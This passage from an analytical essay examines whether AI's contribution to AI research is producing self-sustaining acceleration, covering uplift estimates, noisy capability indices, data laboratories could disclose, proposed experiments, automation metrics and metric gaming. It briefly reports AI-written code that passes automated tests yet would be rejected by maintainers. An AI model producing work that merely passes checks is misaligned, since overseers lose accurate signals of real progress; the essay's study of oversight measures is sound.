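This removes much of the apparent conflict. Anthropic could say in April that AI had not come close to doubling the company's overall pace, even though its staff reported a fourfold gain in their own output. The 1.6-fold effect implied by METR's assessment also requires a roughly fourfold gain in output, well below what staff reported in November.

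Cotra calculates in the opposite direction, starting with AI having doubled the pace of progress. If better methods supply between half and two-thirds of progress, they have to arrive 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.

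The uplift also has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of faster progress, it would need to be perhaps tenfold. Staff report a similar gain, twelvefold, but the agreement is weak support because self-reports have been too high before and Cotra considers much lower or higher values plausible.

A rise in uplift from fourfold in March to twelvefold in the autumn would be remarkable, but it would not by itself mean that the loop has become self-sustaining. dprkay puts the recent AECI trend at about 29 points a year, or 17 points in seven months, so each point would have raised the uplift by 6 or 7 percent. If AECI points are comparable to ECI points, that is less than half of the 15 percent per point that Cunningham and colleagues estimate self-sustaining acceleration requires.

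## The data that would tell slowing from accelerating self-improvement

Whether self-improvement speeds up depends on a few quantities that outsiders can only guess at, such as how much more research a laboratory gets done for each extra ECI point. AI companies could measure most of these now, partly from accounts and logs they already keep. Without that data, outsiders have to wait for a change in the capability trend, which could take years to show.

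### How long a capability curve takes to decide

Suppose that a capability index is rising by 15 points a year. From today its slope either stays the same, or grows or shrinks at a continuous rate of 20 percent a year. If the slope changes at rate $q$, the total gain after $t$ years is

$$\frac{15}{q}\left(e^{qt} - 1\right),$$

with $q = 0.2$ for the growing slope and $q = -0.2$ for the shrinking one.

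| Years | Points gained, shrinking slope | Steady slope | Growing slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6 | 15.0 | 16.6 |
| 2 | 24.7 | 30.0 | 36.9 |
| 3 | 33.8 | 45.0 | 61.7 |

After one year, the slowing and accelerating cases each differ from the steady case by less than two points, a gap too small to detect in such noisy scores. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, a score of 154.0, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. On Anthropic's own index, dprkay noticed gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between models that probably came from the same pretraining run. With noise of about two points per model, one unusually good or bad release could hide the change.

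The gaps grow to between five and seven points after two years, which looks sufficient only if the original slope is known. Someone who has to estimate the slope from the same two years could draw a straight line from the start of the accelerating curve to its end, and the line would be only 1.8 points above the curve at the midpoint. Over three years, the midpoint gap grows to 4.6 points, so an acceleration of this size might take about three years to detect with confidence. More frequent releases would average out some of the noise, but not an error that affects all recent models alike, as when benchmarks happen to suit the latest training methods.

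Even a clear bend in a benchmark trend would not establish its cause, as the disputes over OpenAI's and Anthropic's speed-ups have shown. Burtsev therefore recommends estimating how strong the feedback is and how much harder research gets over successive development cycles, instead of relying on the trend's slope. Companies could reconstruct past cycles from their records instead of waiting several more years for an answer.

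### What each position predicts

The table lists observations on which the three positions differ.

| Observable | Slowing | Steady | Speeding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth while staff and chips grow at their usual rate | Falls | Stays constant | Rises |
| Efficiency growth with staff and chips held fixed | Falls | Falls | Rises |
| Research gain per ECI point | Stays well below 15% | Stays below 15% | Grows past about 15% |
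| Attempts and compute per accepted improvement | Rise faster than the laboratory's capacity to try things | Rise about as fast as that capacity | Rise more slowly, or fall |
| Size of successive gains | Each model generation adds a smaller percentage to efficiency | Each adds about the same percentage | Each adds as much or more, in less time |
| Response when compute growth pauses | Progress fades even faster | Progress slows until growth resumes | Progress dips at most, then speeds up again |

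Holding staff and chips fixed is the best test for self-sustaining acceleration, but it can't distinguish between the other two positions, because both predict a fall. They differ on whether growing inputs will keep making up for growing difficulty. The 15 percent threshold assumes a return to research of about one, and a higher return would lower the threshold.

A pause in compute growth would be informative fairly quickly if the company measured efficiency directly. Suppose that efficiency has been tripling every year, both exponents in the Jones equation are one, labour supplies a third of research effort, and compute then stops growing. After 12 months, efficiency would be growing 1.9-fold a year if labour, including AI labour, grows 2.5-fold a year, and 2.4-fold a year if labour grows tenfold. A self-improvement loop above the threshold would eventually raise the pace again without any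 new chips. In all these cases, capability growth would slow more than efficiency growth, because training runs would stop growing too.

The number of attempts per improvement is the most direct measure of how sparse the search space is, but it is easy to misinterpret. The next table shows figures for a hypothetical laboratory in two quarters, one year apart.

| | First quarter | A year later |
|---|---|---|
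| Attempts | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Compute per attempt (units) | 1 | 0.2 |
| Accepted improvements | 30 | 60 |
| Average gain per improvement | 1% | 0.4% |
| Attempts per improvement | 33 | 167 |
| Compute per improvement (units) | 33 | 33 |
| Total gain in efficiency | 35% | 27% |

Only the last row shows whether the laboratory's progress slowed or accelerated. The laboratory used twice as much compute and gained less efficiency, so its progress slowed. Attempts per improvement rose fivefold, which suggests that good ideas are running out quickly, but each attempt used less compute, so the compute per improvement didn't change. The laboratory also found twice as many improvements, which on its own suggests an acceleration. A company could therefore give very different impressions of its progress by choosing which row to publish.

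Public contests can't supply such figures. In its summary of METR's study of the NanoGPT contest, 4o4-ai's *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* notes that the public record includes only successful ideas, whether people or agents tried them. Agents may also have seen the relevant ideas in their training data, so it is hard to tell whether they discovered an idea or recalled it. A laboratory has logs of its failed experiments, so it could solve at least the first problem.

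### The economists' wish list

Cunningham and colleagues attach requests for data to each of the three factors in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

| What laboratories could publish or test | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | Return to research, through the growth of efficiency |
| Staff by seniority, with researchers and engineers separate | Return to research, through the growth of effort |
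| Spending on experimental compute, by research area and over time | Return to research, and how much experiments limit AI labour |
| Spending on running AI for research | Return to research, and response of effort to capability |
| Total research spending, with a matching price index | Return to research, as a cross-check on the growth of effort |
| Randomised trials of what extra capability adds to productivity | Response of effort to capability |
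| AI's results on real training problems, with and without people | Response of effort to capability |
| Efficiency gains at several scales of training | Response of capability to efficiency |

Data on spending to run AI for research would probably be the most valuable, because this spending affects two parts of the condition and no public figures exist. To see how much depends on it, suppose that each year efficiency triples, staff grow 2.5-fold, experimental compute grows 3.3-fold and AI labour grows tenfold. Suppose also that an ECI point is worth 30 percent more AI labour, the top of the range from older data.

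| AI labour's share of research spending | Staff's share | Growth of research effort | Return to research | Effort gained per ECI point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 3.4-fold | 0.90 | 3% | 0.18 |
| 30% | 20% | 4.4-fold | 0.75 | 9% | 0.44 |
| 50% | 10% | 5.6-fold | 0.64 | 15% | 0.62 |

A higher share strengthens the response to capability but also lowers the estimated return, because it means more effort went into the same efficiency gain. The first effect is larger, so the loop is more than three times as strong in the bottom row as in the top row. All three results would be higher if efficiency were growing faster than threefold, so the request for efficiency data matters nearly as much.

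The price index used to adjust total spending can also change the result. Suppose research spending grows fourfold in a year, with two-thirds going to compute and a third to staff. If the price of compute falls by 30 percent and wages rise by 10 percent, research effort grows 4.9-fold. If efficiency triples, the return is 0.69, compared with 0.79 without the price correction. No standard price index suits AI research, so Cunningham and colleagues propose that each laboratory build its own.

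The method also treats a company's budget shares as a guide to what each input is worth. If the company spends its money badly, the shares reflect only what its managers believe. Shortages can also distort the shares, because a laboratory that wants more chips but can't get them will spend less on compute than compute's value to research would justify.

A single year's figures would have limited use because the simple ratio of growth rates becomes unreliable once progress accelerates. Companies would need to publish the figures every quarter so that economists could fit a model to the changing growth rates instead of averaging them.

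### Experiments on researchers and agents

Ho and Whitfill want experiments because disclosure alone can't separate the effects of inputs that grew together. Cunningham and colleagues say that a laboratory would ideally give its teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute and measure how much progress each team made.

This would take many teams because research results vary so much. Suppose the typical spread between teams is half the average team's progress, and extra compute raises progress by 20 percent. Detecting the effect with 80 percent probability would then take about 100 teams in each group. No laboratory could spare that many teams of people.

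Running the experiment with AI agents would be cheaper. Two hundred runs with the $10,000 limit from METR's NanoGPT test would cost at most $2 million, which is very little for a leading laboratory. The company could vary the number of agents and the number of chips independently to estimate how well one replaces the other. The main drawback is that low-cost runs use small models. If more agents can make up for fewer chips at small scale but not near the frontier, the experiment would understate how much compute limits progress.

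The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. The inputs are complements if the product of the first two answers is less than the third, and substitutes if it is greater. For example, with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, doubling either input alone raises research effort 1.33-fold. The product is 1.78, less than the twofold increase from doubling both. With an elasticity of two, doubling either input alone raises research effort 1.46-fold, and the product is 2.12.

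Managers would have to tell a gain of 33 percent from one of 46 percent, which seems too fine a difference to judge by intuition. Asking about a team with ten times as many researchers would separate the two cases better, since research effort would rise 1.8-fold in one and 4.3-fold in the other. But no manager has run such a team, so the answers would be guesses.

A different trial could measure how research effort responds to capability. The laboratory would randomly give some teams its newest model and others an older one, say five ECI points behind. The newer model should roughly double research effort if the response is at the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, or multiply it by about 1.5 if the response is the 9 percent per point that Cunningham and colleagues estimated. Researchers might also object less to using an older model than to giving up AI entirely. Programmers' reluctance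 to work without AI undermined METR's repeat of its trial with them.

Such a trial has to measure what whole teams achieve, not how quickly individuals finish tasks. If staff supply a third of research effort and compute supplies the rest, staff output would have to rise eightfold to double the total.

Companies could also learn from small, unplanned compute shortages, such as when a product launch takes chips away from researchers for a month. They could compare the affected teams' progress with that of other teams. However, managers probably take chips from the least promising projects first, which would make the shortage seem less harmful than it was.

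### Measuring how much of the research AI does

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures of how far AI has taken over research and how this affects progress and human oversight. They recommend using several together because none tracks automation perfectly. The table lists five of them, along with other factors that could cause the same change in each.

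| Measure | Possible sign of more automation | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Less of their own coding and analysis, more directing and checking AI | New company priorities |
| Number of researchers | A fall | Tighter funding or a change of strategy |
| Use of compute | A larger share for running AI inside the company | Staff use AI more freely without getting more done |
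| Compute's share of research spending | A rise | Larger experiments |
| Actions AI may take without approval | A longer list | Greater tolerance of risk |

To measure how researchers spend their time, software would classify what is on their screens. It would miss time spent thinking away from a computer, and it raises privacy problems. But uplift calculations such as Kwa's depend on the share of researchers' time that goes to coding, and the software would replace a guess at that share with a measurement.

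Headcount is a poor early signal of full automation. Chan and colleagues expect human work to become more valuable before then, because AI makes each researcher more productive while people still limit the pace of research. A laboratory might therefore hire faster as it approaches full automation, then suddenly need far fewer people.

Compute's share of spending was already rising before AI could do much research, so this measure is useful only if a company separates the compute that runs AI researchers from the compute for experiments.

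Most of these measures are about the extent of automation. To measure the pace of progress, Chan and colleagues propose tracking how much less compute is needed each year to reach the same performance, both in training and in running the models. This is close to the efficiency data the economists want. But it can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data or larger training runs, and it doesn't show whether the best attainable performance is rising. The compute needed to score 50 percent on a test could fall every year while the highest score stayed at 75 percent.

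Another of their measures, the rate of defects in AI-written code and analyses, would help estimate how much of the feedback remains after testing and deployment, a factor the economic model leaves out. If AI produces twice as many changes but engineers later remove half of them, the successor model benefits no more than before. Chan and colleagues would record how serious each defect was and when someone found it, because a flaw found only after a training run does much more harm than one a reviewer catches the same day.

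### What laboratories publish and withhold

Laboratories already release some of this data. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic has published figures on its contributors' productivity, its ability to oversee AI agents, and AI's role in development. OpenAI has reported on similar subjects and on the speed of experiments, and has broken down agents' success rates and need for human help by estimated task length. Both companies have also published their pretraining loss. METR wrote in July that laboratories had released a lot of useful data in the preceding six months but could release much more.

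These figures mostly describe activity (code, agents, experiments and hours). The economists' most important requests are for data on the money and compute used and the resulting efficiency, and that data remains largely secret. Some of the evidence clearly exists. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied on internal tests of AI research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, whose results the report only summarised.

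Competition is the main reason companies keep this data secret, and the main reason for Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment. A rival that learned another company's efficiency was growing quickly would know that large gains were possible, even without knowing how to achieve them. Breakdowns of compute by research area could reveal even more, because they would show where a company expects the next advance.

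Laboratories have less reason to keep some of these numbers secret than others. Checking the condition for self-sustaining acceleration requires growth rates and shares of spending, not methods or dollar amounts. A laboratory could report that its efficiency grew 3.4-fold and its research effort 3.1-fold without naming any of its methods. It could also wait six months before publishing, which would make the figures less useful to competitors but hardly less useful for detecting a trend.

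OpenAI's decision shows that companies will sometimes publish such data despite the competitive disadvantage. Pachocki acknowledged that the loss figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. Mowshowitz then called on Anthropic and Google to follow, arguing that the figures need not be comparable between companies at first, because the trend within each company matters most. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve four days later.

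### What evaluators and reporting rules could add

An evaluator inside a company can examine evidence that the company would never publish and check how the company produced its figures. METR did this at Anthropic for 11 weeks, though Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. With longer access, an evaluator could take a random sample of experiments, including failures, and measure how much compute each accepted improvement required. Repeating this measurement every quarter with the same definitions would be more useful than one deeper investigation, because the disagreement is about a trend.

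Evaluators can also correct a misleading summary. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been a more informative description of Anthropic's speed-up than "less than two".

Redaction limits how much outsiders learn. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. An agreement could go further by listing a few numbers that the company may not redact, such as the growth of research effort, rounded to the nearest half. Both sides would have to choose these numbers before either knew whether they would be embarrassing.

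Governments could collect the same data from every company. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting, possibly with published industry totals. They think the distribution of compute and compute's share of research spending are promising metrics to collect. Published totals protect each company's data less well when few companies report. If three companies report and the government publishes the sum, each can subtract its own figure and learn the combined figure for the other two.

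METR's *Notes* list a guide to rules that cover leading developers, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the EU's Code of Practice. These rules focus on safety frameworks and incidents, so they would need additions to reveal much about the pace of research. Mandatory reporting on a fixed schedule would have a clear advantage over voluntary disclosure because it would include quarters with unremarkable or unfavourable figures. A company that can choose when to publish may do so when its figures look good or support a policy it favours.

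### Moving targets and gaming

Laboratories constantly change which work they give to AI, and this alone can reverse a trend in its success rate. Suppose agents attempt 100 routine tasks a week and succeed at 90. After an upgrade, staff also give them 100 harder tasks, and they succeed at 60 of those. The success rate has fallen from 90 to 75 percent, but the agents now complete 150 tasks instead of 90. OpenAI's breakdown by task length reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because tasks of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty.

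Surveys can fail in the same way. Chan and colleagues note that researchers may stop reporting the benefit from a task that AI has fully taken over, because they no longer think of it as part of their job. They may also get used to a tool and expect more from it. Either way, self-reported uplift could level off while automation continues.

The choice of tasks also affects the research gain per ECI point. If a laboratory automates the easiest work first, early gains will be large and later ones small, and a simple extrapolation will predict a slowdown. If people must approve every change until a model meets a reliability standard, the gain may be small for years and then jump. Cunningham and colleagues list laboratories' decisions about what to automate as a subject for future modeling. Until that modeling is done, a falling gain per point is weaker evidence of slowing than it looks, and a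 sudden rise is weaker evidence of lasting acceleration.

The laboratory could avoid these shifts by repeating a fixed set of old tasks with every new model. But models soon complete nearly all the tasks in any fixed set, and companies may train on similar ones. Work can also pass an automatic test without being useful. METR found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the recent AI-written changes that passed the tests of a popular programming benchmark. An improvement should therefore count as accepted only once it has been used to train a finished model.

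People are more likely to game a measure once it has consequences. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* mentions that the company doesn't reward staff for how many lines of code they write, so they have had little reason to inflate the company's best-known statistic. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had proposed thresholds at which its automation measures would trigger limits. There is therefore little incentive to manipulate those measures for now.

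Anthropic's threshold for a doubled pace of progress has consequences, and METR's different analyses of the benchmark data gave figures on both sides of it. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold, or a critic who wanted to show that it was well above, could find a defensible method that gave that result. Choosing the method before seeing the data would prevent this. The method would have to specify which models count, which date starts the comparison and what happens when a benchmark becomes too easy.
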